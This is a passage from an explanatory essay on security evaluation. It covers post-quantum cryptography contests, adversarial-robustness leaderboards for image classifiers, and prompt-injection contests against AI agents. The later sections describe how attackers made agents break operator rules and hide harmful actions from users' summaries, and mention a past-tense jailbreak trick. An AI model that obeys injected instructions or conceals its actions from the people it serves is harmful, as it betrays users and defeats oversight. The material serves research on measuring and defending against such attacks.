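SIKE, one of the ten, came close to being chosen. It let two computers agree on a secret key, and was based on a hard problem about elliptic curves that cryptographers had been using for this purpose since 2011. Its very small keys attracted interest. Google and Cloudflare used it in a large experiment, and in 2021 one of its advocates described it as "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST chose four other algorithms to standardise and kept SIKE as one of four for further study, calling it an attractive candidate because of its small keys and messages.

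A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret key of SIKE's smallest proposed version in about ten minutes on one processor core. Their attack relied on a theorem from 1997. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale found a similar attack independently. Microsoft, whose researchers had helped to design SIKE, had offered $50,000 in 2021 for breaking a deliberately small version, and it paid Castryck and Decru.

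A larger version would not have saved SIKE. Its designers meant the largest one to withstand 2<sup>256</sup> operations, but by 2023 researchers could break it in 11 seconds. A security margin protects against attacks that improve gradually, and this one exploited the structure of the design. In early 2022, Ward Beullens had already broken a version of Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final group in 2020. His attack took an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

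In both cases the contest worked, in that the attack appeared before NIST had issued a standard. But the problem underlying SIKE had gone unbroken for eleven years, almost four times as long as the 36 months in Bernstein's model, and an organiser with a tighter deadline might well have chosen SIKE.

### The new standards

NIST (2024) released its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures. In 2025 NIST also picked HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the older methods. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat,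 cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their designers used lattices with extra algebraic structure to make them fast. FrodoKEM, an older and slower entry, doesn't use that structure, and it sends around 20,000 bytes for every new key exchange. NIST praised FrodoKEM's conservative design but wrote that standardising it could probably wait, because NIST wanted an algorithm that performed acceptably in most applications.

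In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an unreleased version of its Claude model, on some structured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack exploits the lattices' algebraic structure. If NIST's standards were scaled up, their resistance to quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The attack is useless against the standards at their actual sizes. Martin reports the group's estimate that it would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, vastly more than the best attacks already known. The group found no quantum improvement against unstructured lattices like FrodoKEM's, and NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

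As with Rijndael and Serpent, NIST chose the faster of two unbroken designs, but this time the first theoretical weakness appeared in the one it chose. That does not make the choice wrong. The group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it is unknown whether any improvement will make the actual standards easier to break.

### Too few cryptanalysts

The months in Bernstein's model stand in for analysts' work. Bernstein points out that few people can analyse ciphers well and are willing to do it in public. A competition gives them more to analyse, because many of the entries would not exist without it. He doubts that a design necessarily gets more attention per year inside a competition than outside one.

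Cryptographers raised this problem during the AES contest. NESSIE, a European project, told NIST that analysts had put very limited effort into the five finalists, certainly compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. NIST's post-quantum project started with 69 entries, many of them more complicated than a block cipher.

A contest can select a cipher that is later broken. In 2008 the committee of eSTREAM, a European contest for stream ciphers, selected eight ciphers. Researchers then showed how to break one of them, F-FCSR, very efficiently from 13 megabytes of its output, and the committee removed it five months after announcing the selection.

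Reducing the number of ciphers helps because analysts can spend more time on each one that remains. But they may look first at the fastest entries, which are the most likely to win and perhaps the easiest to break. If they break those entries, the prize goes to a slower design that they have barely examined.

AI may change this faster than any reform of the contests. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but they said the weaknesses had always existed and that NIST's post-quantum standards did not have them. Years of expert scrutiny had evidently not made these flaws public.

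Having more analysts helps future contests but makes past survival harder to interpret. A curve of p(M) drawn from old breaks applies to the future only if attackers remain about as capable as they were. If a model can do years of analysis in weeks, many breaks that would otherwise have taken decades to find could come at about the same time, including breaks of designs long in use. In its statement, NIST called it both prudent and urgent to re-evaluate projections as analytic tools improve.

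### The case for competitions

Public attack is very good at exposing weak designs. Researchers broke five of the 15 AES entries within a year and 21 of the 69 post-quantum entries in the first stage, before anyone had to rely on them. Some of these breaks took seconds. Without a competition, a company might have put one of these designs into a product, and its customers, like Telegram's users, would have relied on it until a cryptographer chose to examine it.

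Competitions also reward published attacks in two ways that open challenges do not. An analyst who breaks a leading candidate gets a well-known paper, and a designer who breaks a rival's entry improves their own entry's chances.

Bernstein does not want to abolish competitions. He writes that he can think of many more failures among algorithms selected without one. He gives no count, so this is an expert's impression, but it agrees with the history of DES and Dual EC. He also ran CAESAR, a competition that began in 2013 and chose authenticated ciphers, which hide a message and reveal any tampering with it. When he reviewed it 43 months after the final choice, nobody had publicly broken any of the six winners. He adds that this does not guarantee that anyone has found the best attacks.

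### Better ways to choose

An organiser could require larger margins. Bernstein imagines requiring every cipher to have twice as many rounds as it seems to need, which he thinks would prevent most breaks, though not all. Entrants have little reason to add extra rounds voluntarily after what happened to Serpent. When Bernstein entered his own cipher, Salsa20, in eSTREAM, he gave it 20 rounds. He held back the faster versions at first because people might have read them as a sign that he lacked confidence in fewer rounds. The committee eventually selected a version with 12.

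An organiser can reward speed without sacrificing security margin by comparing designs at equal strength and letting users put the computation they save into extra rounds. By Bernstein's estimates, Salsa20 needs eight rounds to withstand the known attacks at the usual security level, which takes 54 operations per bit of data, and Serpent needs 12 rounds, which takes 75. With a limit of 80 operations per bit, a user could run 12 rounds of Salsa20, four more than necessary, but could not add even one round to Serpent's 12. The example favours Bernstein's own cipher, but the method would work for any cipher in the comparison. In practice, users seldom get to choose the number of rounds.

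A longer schedule gives late breaks time to appear. Bernstein planned five years for CAESAR, but it took six because designers and analysts kept asking for more time. In his illustrative example, a 180-month contest would have caught the ten late breaks that a 36-month one missed. But users need something in the meantime. During the AES contest, many still relied on DES, although its keys were already too short. A delay today would leave people with RSA and elliptic curves, so the review group advises against slowing the move to post-quantum standards.

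Experts often suspect that a cipher is weak before anyone can break it, and a rule that eliminates only broken ciphers ignores those suspicions. Cryptanalysts had warned about both MD5 and SIKE before they were broken. For CAESAR, Bernstein assembled a committee of 17 specialists who could consider more than the published attacks when they voted, and he served as non-voting secretary. He admits that he can't prove their judgement beats picking the fastest unbroken cipher. Specialists are often entrants too, and three of the 17 had helped design one or more of the six winning ciphers. If organisers marked a design down for every suspicion, rivals would also have a reason to raise superficial ones.

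The remaining option is to choose more than one winner, which NIST considered for AES. Supporters argued that a second standard would already be in products if somebody broke the first, and that a pair could offer both high security and high speed. Opponents argued that two standards would cost more to build, make it harder for products to work together, and might suggest that NIST trusted neither. Most attendees at the final conference wanted a single algorithm. Nechvatal and colleagues agreed, partly because other approved ciphers, such as Triple DES (a strengthened form of DES), would remain available as a fallback.

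NIST chose several algorithms for its post-quantum standards, based on different mathematics. A second standard limits the damage from a break only if people can switch to it quickly, and it does not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Hybrids address that problem by using two methods at once, so an attacker has to break both. The gain depends on the two methods failing independently, as with layered filters on a chatbot. Two lattice systems would not fail independently, because a single advance could break both.

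Browsers usually combine ML-KEM with an older method, and Ivezic reports that NIST's transition plan confirms that such hybrids can be officially validated. The older method protects users if somebody learns to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer would break the older method. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and the highest security level that each application can support. It also strongly recommends that NIST standardise more public-key systems of diverse design, even if they are less efficient.

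## Leaderboards for defences against adversarial examples

NIST decided against ranking its finalists by a numerical score, but researchers who defend image classifiers against adversarial examples rank their designs that way, to a hundredth of a percentage point. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a program gets them wrong.

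The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each shows one of ten kinds of thing, such as a frog or a truck. Every pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. *Initial Query*, a page on the website of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, reproduces the main public ranking as it stood in about early 2024. An ordinary, undefended network on that list classifies 94.78% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 0.0% of the altered ones.

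An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change in each colour value would raise or lower the network's error. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every value a little in the direction that raises the error and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and L is a smooth measure of error, because a loss that is only 0 or 1 has no useful slope. The operation Π limits the change in each value to at most 8.

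### An upper bound and a lower bound

Let Δ be the set of permitted changes. Robust accuracy is the share of the n test photographs that a classifier gets right under every change in Δ:

$$\text{RA}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\big]$$

One photograph has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit. That makes about 10<sup>3780</sup> altered versions, which is too many for anyone to try them all.

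Testers therefore rely on the bounds described earlier, an upper one from attacks and a lower one from certificates:

$$\text{share certified} \;\le\; \text{RA}(f) \;\le\; \text{share that survived the attacks}$$

The lower bound from proofs and the upper bound from attacks are occasionally close. One network on Carlini's copy of the ranking was proven robust on 32.24% of the photographs and scored 32.64% under the standard attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies within that gap of 0.4 points. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs correctly, and it ranks 88th. The network in first place scores 71.07% but has no certificate, so its score is only an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

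### Why a weak defence can lead

Let M be a defence's measured robust accuracy and T its true robust accuracy. Let G be the share of photographs that some permitted change would turn into a failure, but for which the attack found no such change. Then

$$M = T + G$$

Suppose defence A is truly robust on 50% of inputs, and the attack misses adversarial examples for another 5%, so A scores 55%. Defence B is truly robust on 30%, but something in its design interferes with the attack, which misses adversarial examples for another 40%. B therefore scores 70% and leads the ranking.

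The usual remedies for a noisy leaderboard do not help. A larger test set shrinks sampling error, but with a million photographs A would still score 55% and B 70%. Nor does G cancel when two defences take the same test, as the difficulty of the new photographs largely did in the rebuilt ImageNet test, because G depends on how well the attack suits each defence. If T and G are unrelated across the entrants, the best straight-line estimate of the share of any lead that is real is

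$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_G^2}$$

where the sigmas are the standard deviations of T and G. If true robustness varies by 5 points and the attack's misses vary by 20, a 10-point lead is worth about 0.6 points of real robustness. If the misses vary by only 1 point, it is worth about 9.6.

This can happen without cheating, because a designer who tries twenty ideas against the same attack and keeps the one with the best score will tend to keep one that this attack is bad at breaking. It is also much easier to make a classifier resist one particular attack program than to make it robust.

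The published scores of two defences ranked them in the wrong order. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked photographs, had a published score of 45.8% in 2017, and later attacks lowered it only to 44.04%. K-winners-take-all, a 2020 design that silences all but the strongest signals in each layer of a network, had a published score of 52.4%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that a standard set of attacks reduced this score to 18.50%, and that repeating one of those attacks from 30 random starting points reduced it to 7.40%. The original test had therefore overstated the design's score by at least 45 points.

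### Three years of broken defences

In 2017 Google researchers ran a competition at NIPS, a machine learning conference. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. In all, 107 teams entered defences, 91 entered attacks meant to cause any error, and 65 entered attacks meant to cause a chosen error. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences and ranked each defence by the share of attacked images it classified correctly. The winning team, from Tsinghua University, scored about 95% with a network that cleaned each image before classifying it. The runner-up scored about 92% by resizing and padding images at random.

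Both results depended on the attackers not knowing the defences. In 2018 Athalye and Carlini attacked the winning method with full knowledge of it and reduced its accuracy to 0%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by the same two researchers and David Wagner, reports the same result for the runner-up's randomising step when used alone. The contest was designed to test defences against programs written without seeing them, and it did. It also averaged over attacks, which can hide how vulnerable a defence is. If one attack fools a classifier on half the images and a second fools it on the other half, its average accuracy is 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image always succeeds.

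Madry, Makelov and colleagues, at MIT, did the opposite in 2017. They trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adversarial training and invited anyone to attack them. At first they kept the networks secret, then they published them, and they ranked the attacks. Their training method solves a problem with the attacker already inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

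In each round of training, PGD searches for the worst change to each photograph, and the network then adjusts its parameters to classify the altered photograph correctly. Many people attacked the CIFAR-10 network, but its accuracy under attack fell only from 45.8% to 44.04%, and by 2021 the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The lack of a larger drop is much stronger evidence of robustness than an unclaimed prize usually is, because the network was public and the attempts are on record. Croce and colleagues warn, however, that attackers had tuned some methods to the specific networks on the leaderboards.

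Most other defences did much worse. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine from papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed robustness to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Seven of the defences relied on making the gradient useless. Some rounded the colour values, so that a small change had either no effect or a large one, and others added randomness, so that the gradient pointed somewhere different each time. The paper's attacks replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients both used adversarial training.

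Designers learned from this that they should attack their own defences adaptively, and many tried. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had tried this, and circumvented all of them. Designers are evidently poorly placed to test a defence they have spent months on and whose survival their paper depends on.

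Such corrections take expert labour and bring little reward. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) remark in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers do not usually consider breaking one defence a contribution, so attack papers tend to break many at once. A defence with an unusual design may therefore keep its inflated score because it does not fit with the others that a paper attacks.

Croce and Hein responded in 2020 with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different measure of error. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients and tries random changes, using only the network's outputs. The attacks run in sequence, each on the photographs that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more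 than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one, often by more than 10 points.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench, which opened in 2020, built a permanent leaderboard on AutoAttack. Entrants must describe their method in a public paper and share the trained network, and the maintainers run the attacks themselves. If an entrant supplies only a score, the maintainers mark the listing "unverified" and may remove it. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to send in attacks on each defence, and too few did.

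Three rules exclude the kinds of defence that AutoAttack tests badly.

- *The gradient must not be zero.* Otherwise an attacker has to use weaker methods or work out a stand-in for each design by hand.
- *The network must give the same answer every time.* Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also blurs the definition of robust accuracy, because the same photograph may pass on one run and fail on the next.
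- *The network must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies.* Some defences search for a cleaner version of each image before they label it, and computing a gradient through that search is very difficult or very expensive.

These rules reduce the variation in G, but they also exclude some honest work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and is the basis of some certificates, and that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable scores for a narrower set of defences, and promised to relax the rules if somebody found a standard way to test the rest. Defences with certificates may enter if they meet the rules.

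For the cases that are still missed, the leaderboard has a second column showing the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved. In a project description copied on Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers argue that adaptive attacks are useful but slow and by definition not standardised, and that with some restrictions on the entries, testers can estimate robustness accurately mostly without them. On the software's PyPI page, they offer to add any better attack that somebody sends. AutoAttack also raises a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack uses less information than those attacks, so if it finds many failures that they missed, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

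The warning and the second column have helped correct at least one inflated score. An entry based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the early 2024 list, but the software flagged it. Its designers had built it on top of an existing network with a score of 66.56%, so testers made altered photographs that fooled the existing network and tested the new one on them. The entry's robust accuracy fell to 64.20%, and it ranks twelfth, below the network it was meant to improve.

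The four defences at the bottom of the same list date from 2019 and 2020 and have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%. Two appeared at major conferences. The ranking cannot undo the attention they got, but a newcomer who looks them up will learn that they do not work.

### How far the top score has risen

The table gives the best CIFAR-10 results over time, using the lowest score from any known attack.

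| Year | Main change | Unaltered photographs right | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger networks and better training settings | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Better ways of varying the training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million computer-generated training images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
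| 2023 | The same number of generated images, with a redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Larger scale | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented the 2024 network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Later that year, *MeanSparse* (2024) reported a new record of 75.28%. Its method adds a step to an already trained network that ignores small variations of each internal signal around its average, so that an attacker cannot exploit them. This also flattens the gradient there. On RobustBench, an attack that used a smooth stand-in for the step lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition. The selection problem accounted for about two points here, compared with 45 for k-winners-take-all.

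By February 2026 nobody had updated the project's code for 11 months, according to Ecosyste.ms, so 73.71% was probably still the record. On ImageNet, where the limit on changes to each colour value is half as large, the robust networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) scored between 26% and 64%.

The rise of almost 30 points on CIFAR-10 looks real. All the networks in the table use adversarial training, so their gradients are informative, and quite different attacks give results within a few tenths of a point of each other. These results are strong evidence, though not proof. The rise is also the kind of progress that leaderboards produce elsewhere, with small gains from more data and larger models adding up over several years.

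A robust accuracy of 73.71% is a poor security result, because it means that known attacks fool the best network on more than a quarter of the photographs. Croce and colleagues also found that robustness varied widely between the ten kinds of object, with deer among the worst, so an attacker who can choose the kind of object can succeed more often than the average. Robust networks also do worse in ordinary use. *VanillaBench* compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found that the robust ones were between 4.8 and 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs.

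### Lorenz's objection

Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues concluded in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a Suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that a RobustBench score is a doubtful guide to robustness in practice. They argued that changes of up to 8 in every colour value are unrealistically large. Simple detectors caught nearly all of AutoAttack's altered photographs, and people could see the changes. Some other attacks succeeded about as often and were much harder to detect. Gradient-based attacks also became easier to detect as image resolution increased, so a result on tiny photographs may not carry over to larger ones.

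The detection result is weaker than it seems because AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for changes that fool both it and the classifier, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. A detection rate measured on AutoAttack's photographs is therefore an upper bound on the rate against an adaptive attacker, as the robust accuracies are.

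The complaint about size has more support. RobustBench's maintainers say the limits they took from the literature should leave the right answer unchanged. But when Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered photographs that had fooled their best network, they found that some no longer looked like the original object. They estimated that human accuracy on this test would level off at around 90%. If so, a network that scored 100% would have to be using something other than what the photographs show to match some of the labels.

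The two sides disagree less about the benchmark's practical relevance than the title of Lorenz's paper suggests. The maintainers call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and they write that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. They defend the benchmark as a way to find out which training ideas work.

### Ranking the attacks

A defence's measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack used to test it, so several groups have started to rank attacks. Ranking defences can favour those with undeserved high scores, because a defence also scores well when the tester fails to find a successful attack. An attack scores by producing altered photographs, and anyone can check that each one stays within the limit and fools the network. Its score can be too low if someone ran it badly, but it can hardly be too high.

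*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which compares 102 attacks on nine networks. Every attack gets the same number of queries, meaning passes through the network. For each photograph, AttackBench records the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. It then scores each attack by how close it comes to this combined best result, with 100% as a perfect score. On CIFAR-10, one widely used version of PGD scored 90.9% when taken from one software library and 26% when taken from another. The two implementations differed in details such as the number of restarts and the measure of error. A designer who tested a defence with the second library would, in good faith, have reported it as much more robust.

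The best possible attack is unknown, so a score of 100% means only that an attack matched the best attack in the collection. If all 102 attacks share a weakness, AttackBench cannot detect it.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Adversarial Frontiers* to choose combinations of attacks. Their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the combined result most per query, until it reaches a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per photograph. Raising the limit can never raise a defence's score. A tester can therefore reject a new defence after 4,000 queries if it already does worse than an established one did after 12,000.

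They tested the teams on 13 defences that had played no part in choosing them. Under RobustBench's limit on each colour value, AutoAttack was still stronger by an average of 0.2 points. This supports the leaderboard's scores, since a new collection of attacks, six years later, found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change, the new teams did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 defences and lowered the scores by an average of 1.5 points. One ImageNet defence went from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack's upper bounds are evidently tightest in the setting that most people have worked on.

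Scionis and colleagues also show how much a ranking depends on the limit set on the permitted change. They plotted each defence's accuracy as that limit rose, and the curves often crossed. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as it rose. The defence that came first when the limit applied to each colour value fell into the bottom half under the three other ways of measuring a change. They propose ranking defences by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing one arbitrary limit. Because this averages over limits that may matter very differently to a user, they recommend looking at the curve as well. Their collection contains only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that it does not faithfully test defences with obfuscated gradients. RobustBench's exclusions apply here too.

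An attacker that could automatically study an unfamiliar defence and adapt to it would remove the need for those exclusions. AutoAdvExBench measures whether AI agents can do this. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and ended up with 211 varied defences that had public code. They spent a few hours on each and got the defences from only 46 papers to run. The other papers' robustness claims are very hard to refute because their code is so hard to run, whether or not the defences are robust.

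The benchmark contains 51 implementations from those 46 papers, and 24 exercises, which are tidy versions of known defences that Carlini and a colleague had written for a self-study course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and it breaks a defence if it cuts the accuracy by more than half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the real defences. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of a software library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

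These percentages are out of date, because they come from the models of early 2025 and agents have become far more capable since. The cost was already low, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. If an agent can do the adaptive work that took Tramèr's team months, a leaderboard could afford a fresh adaptive attack on every entry. It would still have to work out why an agent failed, since an attacker can fail for reasons as trivial as a defence's obsolete code.

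### The dispute over language models

Researchers turned to language models while the problem with small photographs was still unsolved. Two position papers from early 2025 discuss what the field should learn from the previous decade. Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers can make progress if they choose simpler, more measurable goals. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more pessimistic. Two of that paper's four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, broke many of the earlier defences. Its first version said that the problems were getting harder to solve and evaluate, and the ICML 2026 version is subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

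Schwinn and colleagues blame the earlier failures on researchers who chased benchmark numbers without testing rigorously. They count more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks got past. They expect outsiders to correct fewer claims about language models, because the models cost more to run and the attacks are inefficient, which gives outsiders less reason to check. G, as defined above, will therefore be large and stay large.

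They propose splitting the problem into narrower ones. A benchmark might test only whether a model can be made to use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than it can judge harm in general. A company could train a model to reveal a key only in response to a certain hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists, so an attack program that finds nothing has failed. They also want the research community to run leaderboards with fixed versions of open models and published attack code. They ask reviewers to discourage attacks that others cannot reproduce.

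The call for more leaderboards has a precedent in RobustBench, though it may seem odd to make that call while blaming the pursuit of numbers. RobustBench came after the wave of broken defences, and its rules were designed to keep out the kind of entry that had caused the trouble.

Rando and colleagues give reasons why the precedent may not transfer to language models. The limit of 8 on each colour value meant that every defence faced the same attacker, whereas someone attacking a language model can write anything and can sometimes retrain the model. Nobody can write down a formula for "harmful", so testers usually ask another language model to judge the answers, and the judge makes its own errors. This creates a new difficulty in evaluating defences, because one that filters answers with a program similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that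 the judge also misses. Gradients help less with text than with images, and in the studies that Rando and colleagues cite, people still found better attacks than programs did. Companies also change their models without notice, so a score may describe a system that no longer exists.

Rando and colleagues still want researchers to work on measurable problems. They consider demonstrations of real weaknesses useful even when the goal is vague, but for advancing scientific understanding they recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems like the one with small photographs. Schwinn and colleagues say that their proposal complements work on real systems and that Rando's paper reinforces their findings. Both groups argue that poor evaluation wasted much of the last decade, that current automated attacks on language models are too weak to measure robustness, and that secrecy makes these problems worse.

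The two groups differ mainly in how much they expect from simplified problems. Rando and colleagues think a standard simplified problem for prompt injection is inherently difficult to design, and note that the one for photographs is still unsolved after ten years of work. Schwinn and colleagues concede that simple problems can mislead. Defences that did well against small changes to colour values failed when the attacker changed an image's colours as a whole. People also discovered that putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past most leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

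The claim that there has been no progress at all is too strong if progress includes making attacks harder, because the effort needed for an attack rose steeply between the two models in AISI's jailbreak tests. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that this is progress on average-case weaknesses, that worst-case security has barely improved, and that without rigorous tests nobody can be sure how much of the apparent gain is real.

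Schwinn and colleagues promised to revisit their arguments a year or more after publication and invited critics to take part. The new title Rando and colleagues gave their paper can be read as a judgement on that first year, though they were already pessimistic at the start.

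## Contests and rankings that score attacks on language models

Skilled people have often found better attacks on language models than programs have, so several organisations now pay them to look for failures, and publish the results. These contests can rank both the attackers and the models. Ranking attackers by the failures they found is mostly reliable, because a transcript shows what the model did and the organiser can run the attack again. A ranking of models by how rarely they failed is harder to interpret, since a model with few recorded failures may be strong, or skilled attackers may have spent their time on an easier one.

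Many of these contests concern prompt injection. In the indirect kind described earlier, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read. An attacker can also use direct prompt injection, typing instructions into the chat to make the agent break its operator's rules.

### The 2025 agent challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents on its website. The contest's sponsors were AISI and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

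The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a rule for the agent to follow and a definition of a violation. In one, a medical assistant must not show a user another patient's records. Entrants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the total number of breaks, speed, and the first break of a target. Programs judged entries immediately, and staff from AISI and its US counterpart could review appeals. Appeals mainly correct wrongly rejected entries, since entrants have no reason to contest a success they were wrongly granted.

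Every model broke the rules in every scenario at least once. The average attack success rate was 12.7%, with 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones. A model's overall rate therefore depends on which kind of attack people tried on it. It also depends on when they tried. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest, after entrants had had weeks of practice, and warn that this may have inflated its rate.

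### From 12.7% to nearly 100%

The same researchers found that ten queries were enough to make most models violate the rules in nearly every scenario. This is consistent with an average success rate of 12.7%, because the two figures measure different things.

The 12.7% is the share of user sessions in which an attack worked. The session total includes beginners, first guesses and failed ideas. A session could contain several attempts, so the rate per attempt was lower, at about 3.4% (62,000 out of 1.8 million).

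For the second figure, the researchers collected attacks that had already worked, removed doubtful ones with a stricter judging program, and sampled up to five for each pairing of model and scenario. This gave them 4,700 attacks. The maximum for 22 models and 44 scenarios is 4,840, so nearly every pairing must have had the full five. They then replayed these attacks against 19 models and counted a scenario as broken if any of the first *k* queries succeeded. With one query, the models failed in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten, most failed in nearly all of them.

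The choice of attacks and the repeated tries both raise the figure. By the k-tries formula, ten independent attempts would have a 29% chance of at least one success if each had a 3.4% chance, 89% if each had a 20% chance, and almost 100% if each had a 60% chance. Most of the gap therefore comes from using proven attacks instead of typical ones.

The lower figure describes the average entrant in the contest, and the higher one describes an attacker with a collection of attacks that others have found. Such a collection stays useful when the target changes. The replayed attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, and attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too. One attack, with only the harmful request changed, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Gray Swan keeps the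 collection private, partly to prevent misuse and partly to keep developers from tuning their models to it.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly more robust.

### The indirect injection contest

Gray Swan ran a later contest on indirect injection alone. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful, and usually had to leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. For example, an agent sorting somebody's email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

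The contest had 41 scenarios, 13 models and a $40,000 prize fund. In 39 of them, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, which is a more reliable test than asking a language model whether an answer is harmful. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the final answer, mainly on whether it hid the attack.

After the organisers removed exact duplicates, 271,588 attempts by 464 people remained, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every one of the 13 models. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once.

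Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. But entrants could try an attack, see the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. An organiser could truthfully report either rate, so comparing contests requires knowing which attempts each one counted.

For every model, the number of breaks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. The curves never flattened, as they would have if attackers had been running out of successful attacks, so the contest ended long before that point. The number of separate weaknesses may not have risen as steadily, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, and an entrant could score repeatedly with small variations on one idea. The organisers also found some attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

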